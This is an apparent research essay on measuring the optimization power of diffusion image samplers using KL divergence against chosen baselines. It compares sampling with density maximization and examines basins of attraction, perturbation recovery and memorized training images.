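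Without a baseline that transforms along with it, a density can be changed as much as one likes by a change of coordinates, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020) in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Under weak conditions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one. In one dimension, replacing each value with its percentile is enough. The two-humped target then becomes a flat density between 0 and 1, with a volume count of exactly 0 bits. Other maps can give each point an arbitrary density, and can even make the densest points the least dense. Le Lan and Dinh studied programs that flag low-density inputs as abnormal, and concluded that such programs rely on unstated assumptions even when the density model is perfect. A bit count based on density alone has the same weakness. But if the same percentile map is applied to both γ and the two-humped target,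 their divergence is still 2.34 bits.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes had arrived at the same correction by asking what a continuous entropy should be the limit of. Start with N discrete points, packed more or less densely according to a density m(x), and spread p over them. As N grows, the ordinary discrete entropy approaches

log₂ N − KL(p‖m)

Jaynes called m the limiting density of discrete points. Differential entropy leaves m out, which amounts to assuming the points are evenly spaced in whatever coordinates we use. With N = 2^(24,576) possible images and m uniform, the expression is the pixel formula rearranged.

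Even "uniform random pixels" involves a choice of m. Ordinary image files devote more of their 256 levels to dark tones, so a stored value of 128 stands for about 22% of full brightness. Half of the pixels are darker than that if the stored values are uniform, but only about 22% are if the amount of light is uniform.

The same hidden assumption appears in the usual picture of a large basin and a small target. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that "larger" and "smaller" must refer to probability. Counting points fails for infinite sets, since any interval around √2 contains as many numbers as the whole positive line. Counting can also mislead for finite sets, because a basin may have more configurations than the target but less probability, and then a move into the target was likely anyway.

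Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses a measure of this kind for the universe as a whole. The second law of thermodynamics drives the universe toward states of maximum entropy. If those states are the target, they take up almost the whole basin, because a configuration picked at random is almost certain to be a nearly uniform gas already. Flint therefore concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Under a baseline concentrated on configurations with stars and galaxies, the same drift would reach a very improbable target.

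### Natural images and base models

When the baseline is random pixels, most of the count for an image sampler comes from features that nearly all photographs share, such as smooth surfaces and continuous edges. These features would add little to the count if the baseline were a distribution of natural images. CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks. If 1% of all photographs at this size fit one of those categories, and the dataset were a fair sample of that 1%, its divergence from the natural-image baseline would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

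Nobody has the distribution of natural images, though, and the obvious substitutes fail. A finite archive of photographs gives probability zero to any picture outside it, so a sampler that produces a single new image would have an infinite count. An image compressor avoids this problem, because any lossless code amounts to a distribution that gives every possible image a probability of 2^(−length). Shen and colleagues list FLIF, a general-purpose image format, at 4.14 bits per value on CIFAR-10, so the divergence of the photographs from FLIF's implied distribution is at least 3,072 × (4.14 − 2.35), or 5,499 bits. That is less than a third of the bound for random pixels but still far more than 6.6 bits, because random draws from FLIF's distribution would not look like photographs either.

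A better model of natural images would close much of this gap, but published code lengths are too coarse to measure the rest. They are rounded to two decimals, and 0.01 bits per value adds up to 31 bits per image.

With a trained model as the baseline, there is no need to describe natural images. "Without optimization" then means that the base model runs without guidance, reward training or selection, and the count measures only what these add. If someone runs a CIFAR-10 sampler and keeps only the cats, a tenth of the images remain, which counts as 3.3 bits. Against a baseline of random pixels, the count would be more than 17,000 bits, and those 3.3 would be a negligible part of it. But an unmodified base model scores zero whatever it produces, so the count can't show whether the model should be trusted. Any use of the count for safety depends on judging that separately.

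*Measuring Optimization Power* already allows for a baseline of this sort. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to presume a base level of intelligence, so they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. The viewpoint also matters, as the chess program Deep Blue shows. Its programmers did the work of building it once, whereas the program faces a separate optimization problem in every game.

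A sampler can be measured against the same two baselines. Relative to random pixels, 100,000 CIFAR-10 images amount to at least 1.7 billion bits of optimization, more than the 1.6 billion bits needed to store a network of 50 million parameters at 32 bits each. Each run adds to this total without making the network larger. If the baseline already includes the trained network, further images add no optimization.

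### Dummy variables

One objection to Flint's definition is that the count is easy to inflate. If we add variables that have nothing to do with a system's task and have the system reset them all to zero, the basin grows with each new variable but the target doesn't. We can make any system appear to be an arbitrarily powerful optimizer this way.

KL divergence has the same problem if the baseline treats the new variables as random. Saving a CIFAR-10 image in a format with a transparency value for each pixel, always set to fully opaque, adds 1,024 constant values and raises the divergence by 8,192 bits. A black border four pixels wide adds 13,824 bits, nearly as much as the bound of 15,360 bits for the photograph at b = 3. A continuous variable that the system sets to exactly zero adds infinitely many bits.

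The arithmetic also points to the remedy. If the added variables d are independent of the image x under both distributions, the divergences add:

KL for x and d together = KL for x + KL for d

The second term vanishes when d has the same distribution under the baseline as under the sampler. So a black border adds nothing to this term if the baseline's pictures have one too. But the formula can't determine which variables the baseline should hold fixed, so someone has to choose them.

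A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to address the arbitrariness of baselines. An ice cube is simpler in this sense than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about either.

One possible baseline for samplers is to write a program by flipping coins, run it, and treat its output as the unoptimized result. If a sampler's program is L bits long, the coin flips produce that sampler with probability at least 2^(−L). The baseline therefore gives every batch of outputs at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the sampler gives it, so the measured optimization power can't exceed L bits, however large the batch is.

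Padding would then add only the few instructions needed to write it, and the 100,000 images would never count for more bits than the program that makes them. However, no algorithm can compute this baseline, and L depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski's objection applies even when everyone agrees on the variables. He starts from Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. To score the friend's driving, one compares it with a baseline in which the driver turns at random. With ten intersections and three choices at each, there are 59,049 possible routes. If 50 of them reach the airport in time, arriving in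 time is worth 10.2 bits.

Demski (2023) points out in *Meaning & Agency* that this baseline differs from the visitor's actual beliefs. The visitor expects the friend to reach the airport by whatever route, so under those beliefs the arrival is no surprise and scores close to zero. To get the random driver, one has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but keep everything known about the streets, the car and the traffic. This requires first separating the agent from its surroundings. Demski suspects that a general procedure for constructing such baselines would need some kind of agency detector. On this view, the measure can be used to check a claim that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

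The objection has less force for a diffusion sampler than for a driver, because the trained network is a separate piece of code that anyone can remove. Even so, there may be several places to draw the line between the optimizer and its surroundings. Many image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, then use a second trained network, the decoder, to turn the result into pixels. If the decoder is part of the optimizer, the baseline is raw noise. If it is part of the surroundings, the baseline is noise passed through the decoder, which already has some of the texture of images. The count against this second baseline can't be higher than the count in the compressed space, because putting two distributions through the same decoder never increases their KL divergence.

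In a related complaint, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds it odd that people who wrote an optimization algorithm, and know what outcome it will reach, should see less optimization in it than a stranger does. By the same reasoning, someone who knew everything would see no optimizers at all. The reply is that the baseline describes a hypothesis that nobody has to believe, namely that no optimizer is present, and the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if that hypothesis were true. Learning how the algorithm works doesn't change the baseline, because it only changes what one expects the algorithm to do and not what would have happened without it.

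This seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's definition. Once p and μ are fixed, two people with opposite expectations will calculate the same KL divergence. Another commenter replies that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimization should presumably explain why. If the baseline must already include the probability of getting a taco in each place, it contains most of that explanation.

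The reply therefore implies that a sampler has no optimization power independent of a baseline. A figure such as 17,357 bits measures a sampler relative to a baseline, so it is incomplete without that baseline, just as a voltage is incomplete without a reference point.

Changing the baseline can reverse the order of two samplers' KL divergences, whereas moving the reference point for voltages shifts them all equally and preserves their differences. For example, the two-humped sampler scores higher against γ than a sampler with a single hump at zero, also with standard deviation 0.5 (2.34 bits versus 0.46), because γ already puts most of its probability near zero. Against a Gaussian with standard deviation 4, which is nearly flat over the region where both samplers' outputs fall, the single-humped sampler scores higher (2.29 bits versus 1.47) because it is more concentrated.

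## Why sampling a distribution differs from maximizing its density

A process that maximized log p(x), the log-density of an output x, would behave very differently from a sampler that draws from p. Matching a distribution therefore can't be treated as ordinary utility maximization with log p(x) as the utility, and Yudkowsky's measure can't be applied by ranking outputs by density. The two processes are easy to confuse because a diffusion sampler moves along the score, which is the gradient of a log-density, and so seems to climb toward the densest outputs.

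### Utility as code length

The best argument for the proposal comes from John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. A code built for a distribution p uses −log₂ p(x) bits to describe an outcome x. Wentworth defines optimizing a system as changing it so that a fixed code needs fewer bits, on average, to describe it. For example, if a code assigns short strings to worlds that contain a house and long strings to worlds that contain only lumber, building the house shortens the description of the world.

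With finitely many outcomes, the definition covers every expected-utility maximizer. Given a utility function u, pick any positive number α and set

p(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Then −log₂ p(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x), so the shortest average description goes with the highest average utility. Conversely, any p without zeros gives a utility function, log₂ p.

Wentworth splits the average code length into entropy plus divergence, as in the earlier bound for photographs. For a process with output distribution q,

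E_q[−log₂ p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

A process can therefore shorten its average code length by producing less varied outcomes, even if it then matches p less closely. In the earlier example, p gives four of eight outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A sampler that follows p has an average code length of 1.75 bits, all of it entropy. A sampler that always produces outcome 1 has a code length of 1 bit, all of it divergence. The second sampler has the higher expected log p and, as with any utility function, no varied sampler can do better than always producing the best outcome.

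Wentworth notes that if the entropy of q can't change, only the divergence from p can, so maximizing utility means matching p as closely as possible. Adding variables to the description of a process can also hold the entropy constant. For example, a process that either flips a coin or rolls a die can be described as one that always does both and then reports one of the results.

This trick doesn't fix the proposal for samplers. Suppose we record a deterministic sampler's starting noise along with its output. The entropy of the pair then equals the entropy of the noise, whatever the sampler does. But in the new target distribution, the output is independent of the noise. A deterministic sampler can achieve that only by ignoring the noise and producing the same output every time, so the repetitive sampler still scores best.

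A utility function also doesn't determine which distribution to sample, because α can be chosen freely. Doubling every utility replaces p with a normalized version of p², which changes the four probabilities in the example to 8/11, 2/11, 1/22 and 1/22. A sampler then has to change its frequencies, while a maximizer still produces outcome 1.

### Energy minus entropy

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes two ways for an agent to achieve goals expressed as a desired distribution over future observations. An "evidence" objective maximizes the average log-probability of the observations under the desired distribution, while a "divergence" objective matches that distribution by minimizing the KL divergence from it.

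In a numerical test, the desired distribution was a sum of two Gaussians, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4. The agent's distribution was also a sum of two Gaussians, with adjustable means and variances. With the evidence objective, it became a very sharp peak at the mode, while with the divergence objective it matched the desired distribution almost exactly.

Millidge and colleagues connect this result to probability matching, a puzzle in psychology. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, always choosing the better option wins 90% of the time. People often choose the options in a ratio of about 90 to 10 instead, which wins only 82% of the time. Matching is a mistake if the goal is to maximize reward, but it is optimal under the divergence objective if the desired distribution is 90/10.

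Physics has a standard vocabulary for the difference. If we call −log p(x) the energy of x, rearranging Wentworth's equation gives

KL(q‖p) = expected energy under q − entropy of q

This is a free energy, which falls when energy falls or entropy rises. A density maximizer only lowers the energy, while a sampler also raises the entropy, even if that means higher energy. The table applies the formula to four possible outputs for the target with humps at −2 and +2.

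| Output distribution q | Average log₂ p | Entropy of q | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | −2.05 | 2.05 | 0 |
| The right hump only | −2.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| A narrow Gaussian at +2, standard deviation 0.05 | −1.33 | −2.27 | 3.61 |
| Always exactly +2 | −1.33 | −∞ | ∞ |

The sampler that never visits the left hump has the same average log-density as the perfect one, so using log p as the utility doesn't reveal the fault. Narrowing the output distribution q raises the average log-density by at most 0.72 bits, while KL(q‖p) grows without limit. A perfect sampler therefore does poorly at maximizing log p, even though it minimizes KL(q‖p) exactly.

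### The mode of a high-dimensional Gaussian

A gap of 0.72 bits, or half a nat, may seem too small to matter. But a Gaussian has this gap in every dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The log-density of the standard Gaussian in D dimensions is

ln γ(x) = −(D/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. The density is highest at x = 0. In a random draw each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages D, and the log-density is on average D/2 below its maximum. For D = 3,072 that is 1,536 nats, or 2,216 bits.

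Individual draws vary little around this average. The standard deviation of ‖x‖²/2 is about 39 nats, so the mode is about 39 standard deviations from a typical draw. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for testing robots, describes the draws as lying on a thin shell of radius about √D, which is 55.4 here. The probability that a draw lands within half that distance of the centre is below 2^(−1,400), because so little of the space's volume lies there.

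If the target were γ, a perfect sampler would return its starting noise unchanged, while a maximizer of log γ would return 3,072 zeros, which display as a uniform grey square.

Aiming for the typical density instead of the highest doesn't fix the proposal either. A list of 3,072 ones has ‖x‖² = 3,072, so its density is typical, yet it looks nothing like noise. *StressDream* therefore describes a typical sample by a collection of statistics rather than by its likelihood alone.

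### What very dense images look like

Trained image models show the same effect, as Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg found when they built a sampler that seeks out high densities. Their paper, *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), describes a sampler that runs normally from pure noise down to a chosen noise level. From there it follows the equation

dy = (f − g² ∇ log p_t) dt

which is the stochastic sampler's equation without the fresh noise. Unlike the deterministic sampler, it keeps the full score term, so the outputs crowd into denser regions. For Gaussian data this leads almost exactly to the densest clean image that fits the noisy one. For real images it is only an approximation. The exact method would make each step at least 6,000 times as expensive as evaluating the score on CIFAR-10.

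Karczewski and colleagues took noisy CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels and compared the new sampler's output with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image. None of the ordinary completions had a higher density than the new sampler's output. They also measured the average negative log-density, in bits per colour value, for several models. The table shows the lowest average reported for each model, and the last column multiplies the gap by the number of colour values in an image.

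| Images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples | Gap per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4.17 | 0.24 | 12,100 bits |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 | 72,500 bits |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 | 377,000 bits |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 | 987,000 bits |

(The CIFAR-10 row uses the model trained for likelihood, with the deterministic sampler as the ordinary one. Negative values are possible because these are densities.)

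The extra density did not make the pictures better. Starting the search at a high noise level gave nearly blank images, a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and a low level gave blurred photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. In a separate test, Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the density, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, the model's log-density had a 97% correlation with how small the image's PNG file was. So a high log p mostly indicates that a picture contains little detail.

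Real photographs also differ enormously in density. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to output an image's log-probability. Among 50,000 greyscale test photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, the densest was about 10^14,000 times as dense as the least dense, a difference of about 47,000 bits. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and scenes full of fine texture had the lowest. Textured scenes still appear in the data because there are far more possible images of that kind.

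If log p were the utility, a photograph of dense foliage would rank tens of thousands of bits below one of a small object on a white background, although both are legitimate outputs. How often a subject appears would hardly affect the ranking, because making one kind of picture twice as common, without changing the variety within it, raises log p for each such picture by only 1 bit.

Guth and colleagues also tried to increase the density directly by running 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from each of several photographs. Most of the pictures became smoother, with some visual artefacts. The log density of one picture rose by about 11,000 bits. Gradient ascent did not raise the density where it was already high.

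*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), a follow-up by the team behind the cartoon experiments, treats density as a control for detail. Multiplying the starting noise by a number slightly below one raises its density and usually makes the finished picture smoother without changing its subject. In tests, a small move toward higher-density noise also raised the density of the output for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of those tested in a larger ImageNet model. Extremely low densities give broken images, and extremely high ones give sketches or blurs.

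### Distance from the baseline and distance from the target

Even though log p is a bad utility, its average still carries information, especially relative to a baseline. For any output x,

log₂ (p(x)/μ(x)) = log₂ (q(x)/μ(x)) − log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

because q cancels. Averaging over the sampler's actual outputs gives

E_q[log₂ (p/μ)] = KL(q‖μ) − KL(q‖p)

The left-hand side is how much more probable the outputs are, on average, under the target than under the baseline. The right-hand side contains the sampler's distance from the baseline and its distance from the target. A perfect sampler has q = p, so its distance from the target is zero and both sides equal KL(p‖μ).

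*A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) gives the same formula for a gambler's long-run winnings, which goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work. The gambler spreads all their money over the outcomes according to p, the bookmaker sets the odds according to μ, and the outcomes follow q. A round with outcome x multiplies the gambler's money by p(x)/μ(x).

Suppose the outcomes come from the faulty sampler that always produces outcome 1 of eight, and a winning bet returns eight times the stake. A gambler who bets according to the target p puts half their money on outcome 1, so their money grows fourfold each round. A gambler who knew about the fault would bet everything on outcome 1 and get eightfold growth. The second gambler's money grows by twice as much per round, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor of 2 is KL(q‖p), which is 1 bit.

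The difference between the two distances isn't a measure of quality, as other faulty samplers for the same target show.

| Sampler | KL(q‖μ) | KL(q‖p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows p | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Swaps the frequencies of outcomes 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Outcome 1 in 25% of runs, outcome 2 in 75% | 2.19 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Always outcome 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The perfect sampler has the same distance from the baseline, KL(q‖μ), as one faulty sampler, and the same difference, KL(q‖μ) − KL(q‖p), as another. The most repetitive sampler has the largest difference. Any report on a sampler's optimization power should therefore give both KL(q‖μ), which measures how far the sampler moved from the baseline, and KL(q‖p), which measures how far it remains from the target.

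### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Training usually measures the distance from the target in the opposite direction. As Shen and colleagues note, maximizing a model's average log-likelihood on the data is equivalent to minimizing KL(p‖q). The two directions can give very different values for an imperfect sampler.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this with a model that draws from a good distribution p 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its density at any image is at least 0.01 p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100 lower than that of p, which is 4.61 nats, or 6.6 bits, for a whole image of any size. The log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.6 bits is 0.002 bits per value, too small to show up in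 the published code lengths.

So KL(p‖q) is at most 6.6 bits, even though the sampler's output is almost always worthless. KL(q‖p) does reflect this failure. If the target is a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation 1, KL(q‖p) is about 3,540 bits.

Log-likelihood's insensitivity to the noise isn't a flaw, given what it measures. Theis and colleagues point out that the same mixture could still classify images or fill in missing pixels well, because the good component dominates once the model is given a real image. Sampling doesn't start from a real image. The opposite failure is also possible, since a model that stores many training images and adds imperceptible noise to them will produce convincing pictures but have a poor likelihood on new ones.

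KL(q‖p) penalizes a sampler only lightly for missing parts of the target. A sampler that produces only the right hump of the two-humped target has a KL(q‖p) of 1 bit but a KL(p‖q) of about 22 bits. Ideally, an evaluation of an imperfect sampler would include both directions.

### Are diffusion samplers optimizers?

People who write about AI alignment disagree about whether image generators count as optimizers. In one argument, one side suggested that asking a generator for a picture of something amounts to asking for the picture most like that thing. The other side replied that diffusion models are not "arg-maxers", meaning programs that search for the input with the highest score. Diffusion models combine a model of which images are realistic with a measure of how well an image fits the text, then sample from the combination. Maximizing the fit alone gives nonsense, like the hallucinatory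 patterns of Google's DeepDream program.

In a related exchange, someone replied that the log-density can reasonably be called a utility and the denoising steps actions, because the score is the derivative of a log-density. A sceptic answered that nobody generates images by searching for the global maximum of the density, and that doing so would give the single most typical image at best and a meaningless adversarial example at worst. The experiments with high-density images support the sceptic. The density also changes with the noise level, so there is no single function to maximize, and the added noise or halved score keeps the outputs from concentrating at the maximum.

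Beren Millidge draws a more useful distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises, like a chess program that searches through moves. An amortized optimizer learns from solved examples how to map problems to solutions, so each new answer takes little computation. Millidge puts nearly all of today's generative models in the amortized group.

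Direct and amortized optimizers differ most clearly when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimizer then finds the best solution, whereas an amortized one finds the correct probability distribution over solutions, given its data. A diffusion sampler is like the amortized optimizer, because better training and smaller steps bring the distribution of its outputs closer to p rather than concentrating them on the densest image. Training on a reward can change the sampler's target, but the new target can still be a distribution.

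The distinction may not always hold. Millidge allows that a network might learn to do direct optimization internally if that were the best way to get the right answers, and that this optimization could extend over several runs of the network when earlier runs pass information to later ones. A diffusion sampler passes its noisy image from step to step, so this can't be ruled out there. Millidge is unsure how likely such internal optimization is in general, and thinks current architectures make it hard within a single run.

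A more basic objection is that any process minimizes something, namely the divergence from whatever distribution q it produces. By this standard, even a rock lying on the ground perfectly samples the distribution of its own states. Wentworth's equivalence makes the problem worse, because it supplies a matching utility function for practically any distribution.

The target should be fixed before anyone looks at the outputs, so that the claim that a sampler minimizes KL(q‖p) can be false. For real samplers it is never exactly true. Suppose the target is the two-humped distribution and an idle process returns its Gaussian noise unchanged. Its distance from the baseline γ is zero and its distance from the target is 4.44 bits, while a perfect sampler is 2.34 bits from the baseline and zero from the target. Choosing γ as the target after the fact would reduce the idle process's distance from the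 target to zero, but its distance from the baseline would also be zero, which shows that it did nothing.

Fixing the target in advance is harder for photographs because nobody can write down their distribution. Guth and colleagues found evidence that networks trained on enough images approach a common target that comes from the data, rather than each defining its own. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of images and compared the log-probabilities that the two networks gave to the same images. With few training images the networks disagreed badly, but with 100,000 images each they gave nearly the same values. This agreement doesn't show that the values are correct, because both networks could have the same bias.

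## Whether a diffusion sampler has a basin of attraction

Fixing the target in advance is not enough to meet Flint's definition, which also requires the system to keep tending toward the same target after it is perturbed. The earlier count of 0 bits for the two-humped sampler did not account for this requirement. Whether a sampler meets it depends on whether the target is one particular output, a set of acceptable outputs, or the distribution p itself.

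### Perturbing a single run

Halfway through its run, the deterministic two-humped sampler has a state that is an even blend of data and noise. The sampler preserves percentiles, so the endpoint of any state is easy to calculate. A state of 1.0 ends at 2.00, and pushing it to 1.4 moves the endpoint to 2.36. A push of the same size across the centre, from 0.2 to −0.2, moves the endpoint from 1.22 to −1.22, which is on the other hump.

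Flint allows for this in the example of a ball in a valley with several low points. A push can send the ball to a different low point, but every low point belongs to the target set, so the system still counts as optimizing. Suppose the sampler's target set is every output within 1 of either peak, which covers about 95% of p. Both pushes then leave the output in the set, but some other pushes don't. If a push leaves the state within about 0.08 of zero, the output falls between the peaks, outside the set. A push from 1.0 to 2.5 gives an output of 3.34, well beyond the right peak.

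If the target is instead the output the run was heading for, the sampler resembles Flint's billiard balls, which don't recover from a push. With a smooth target density like this one, a deterministic sampler can never completely undo a push, because different states at the same moment lead to different outputs. A stochastic sampler has no particular output to return to. It ends on the right hump 78% of the time from a state of 0.2 and 22% of the time from −0.2.

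### How much of a perturbation survives

For Gaussian data there is an exact formula. Let λ be the variance of the data along some direction, and let σ be the noise level when the push occurs, in units where the noising process adds noise without shrinking the signal. The deterministic sampler keeps every state at the same number of standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation falls from √(λ + σ²) to √λ during the rest of the run, so a push along this direction reaches the output multiplied by

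√(λ / (λ + σ²))

Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, derive this factor and use it to explain the older observation that noise added early in a run changes a picture's layout, while noise added late changes its texture. Layout corresponds to directions of high variance, which are the only directions where much of an early push survives. In directions where the data don't vary, λ is zero and the push disappears completely.

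Samplers with fresh noise have a similar formula. Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle (2025), in *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling*, study a family of samplers with an adjustable amount of noise η:

dx = (f − ½(1 + η) g² ∇ log p_t) dt + √η g dw̄

Setting η = 0 gives the deterministic sampler and η = 1 the standard stochastic one. Their solution for Gaussian data implies that a push shifts the average output by the size of the push multiplied by (λ / (λ + σ²)) raised to the power (1 + η)/2, so the standard stochastic sampler's factor is the square of the deterministic one. The table gives both, with the stochastic factor in brackets.

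| Noise level σ at the push | λ = 100 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 (0.50) | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.0001) |
| 1 | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.50) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| 0.1 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.50) |

Neither sampler recovers much from a late push in a direction where the data vary a lot. Flint's square-root program can correct an error at any time if it then runs long enough, but a sampler has a fixed schedule and can correct less and less as the noise falls to zero.

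A push never grows in these units. It can appear to grow in units where the noising process also shrinks the signal, because the same push is then larger relative to the signal. The formula also assumes Gaussian data, and real data are not Gaussian. Wang and Vastola compared this assumption with trained networks on three image datasets. At noise levels of about 1 and above, a Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance accounted for more than 99% of the variance of the learned score. The Gaussian solution tracked the first 15–30% of sampling steps almost perfectly and then became less accurate.

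The largest failures occur at the boundaries between kinds of output. For the two humps, a tiny push to a starting point near zero grows by a factor of about 1,490, because the map must stretch the middle of the bell curve across the valley. A Gaussian has no such boundary, so the formula can't predict a jump from one hump to the other.

### Denoising as descent toward the data

One argument that samplers have a basin treats them as ordinary optimizers that minimize distance to the data. Permenter and Yuan (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, assume that the data lie on a thin surface K within the space of all possible images. Nearly all directions point away from such a surface, so random noise mostly does too. Removing the noise is therefore roughly the same as moving to the nearest point of K.

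If the denoiser found the nearest point exactly, each step of DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, would be a step of gradient descent on half the squared distance to K:

x_new = x − β ∇(½ dist_K(x)²), with β = 1 − σ_new/σ

If the denoiser returned the nearest point in K exactly, each step would multiply the distance to K by σ_new/σ, so the distance would fall in proportion to the noise level. Real denoisers only approximate the nearest point. Permenter and Yuan assume that the error is at most a fixed fraction of the distance, provided the noise level estimates that distance well enough. In 10,000 runs of an ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, the error was at most about 10% of the distance, and the noise level estimated the distance to within a factor of 2.

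With those figures and many small steps, their theorem guarantees that the final distance is at most 1/512 of the starting distance. The starting distance is usually 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set, so the final distance could still be as much as 0.1 to 0.2 diameters. Permenter and Yuan point out that the error need not go to zero, and they finish with one full step to the denoiser's estimate.

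Under this result, the sampler has a target set, K, and something close to a basin of attraction. The guarantee holds only while the noise level matches the state's distance from K, so it no longer applies after a push that moves the state much farther from K without a matching increase in noise.

Distance to K also contains nothing about frequencies. If one image appears twice in the data, its distance from every point stays the same, yet a perfect sampler must produce it twice as often. For a finite dataset, Permenter and Yuan show that the ideal denoiser actually follows the gradient of a smoothed version of ½ dist_K(x)²,

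−σ² ln Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

which has one term for each training image x_i, so a duplicate counts twice. As the noise falls, this function approaches ½ dist_K(x)² itself and the duplicate stops mattering. The information about frequencies is in the smoothing, and the sampler uses it before the noise is gone.

### Memorized images

Basins are easiest to see when the target is the training set itself. Suppose the target gives equal weight to 50,000 different training images, as in CIFAR-10, and the sampler has its exact score. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) gives this score in closed form. Each training image pulls the noisy state toward itself, nearer images pull much harder, and the sampler can only reproduce training images.

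For the deterministic sampler, the starting noise then divides into 50,000 basins, one for each image. The sampler has to produce each image with probability 1/50,000, and all its randomness comes from the start, so each basin holds 1/50,000 of the Gaussian. Choosing one image therefore takes

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

An image that appeared twice in the data would have a basin twice as large and take 14.6 bits. Some starts lie exactly on a boundary and belong to no basin, but they have probability zero under the Gaussian. In a numerical example with two data points, *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a start midway between them stays there and ends at their average.

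This sampler passes Flint's test for single outputs, which the two-humped sampler failed. The run still ends at the same image after a push within a basin. A push into a neighbouring basin makes it end at another training image, like the ball that rolls to a different low point.

Flint's ratio of basin size to target size is infinite here because the basin has positive volume and the target image is a single point. The 15.6 bits instead measure how much information the starting noise must supply to select one training image from the rest. With uniform random pixels as the baseline, hitting one particular training image takes 24,576 bits, of which 24,560 are for landing on any training image and 15.6 are for selecting that one.

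A stochastic sampler with the same perfect score also ends at a training image from practically any start, but the start has almost no influence on which image it reaches. The 50,000 basins therefore no longer exist, and the 15.6 bits come from the noise injected during sampling.

Trained networks do not always divide the space this neatly. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) studies small networks that fit their training data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. Sampling with these networks can still end at sums of several training points, or at points on the boundary of a box whose corners are such sums. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* attributes any creativity in diffusion models to this kind of failure to learn the optimal score function for the training set.

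Researchers also use basins to look for memorization. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) fixes the noise level, treats −log p_t as an energy, and defines a basin as all the points that flow down to the same local minimum. It tracks the average log-volume of these basins for training images, unseen images and generated images while a model trains on photographs of faces. These basins are defined at a single noise level, so they differ from the sets of starting points that lead to each image over a whole sampling run.

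### The typical set as a target

For a target that spreads over every possible output, the typical set is the natural choice of a smaller target set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the standard definition. A batch of n outputs is typical if its average surprise is close to the expected value:

| −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(x_i) − h(p) | ≤ ε

By the law of large numbers, nearly every long batch from p is typical. The volume of the set follows in two steps. Every typical batch has a density between 2^(−n(h(p)+ε)) and 2^(−n(h(p)−ε)). The total probability of the set is close to 1, and volume is probability divided by density, so the volume must be roughly

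2^(n h(p))

The log-volume of the target is therefore about h(p), the differential entropy, in bits per output. If we take the typical set of the starting noise as the basin, the count is h(γ) − h(p) bits per output. For the two humps, this is less than a thousandth of a bit, so the sampler moves the volume but hardly compresses it.

For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and the same added noise as in the earlier calculation, the count is at least 20,573 bits per image. This exceeds the bound of 18,357 bits for KL(p‖γ) because volume weights all points equally, while the Gaussian is densest where the photographs' pixel values lie. The count also depends on the units, because differential entropy does.

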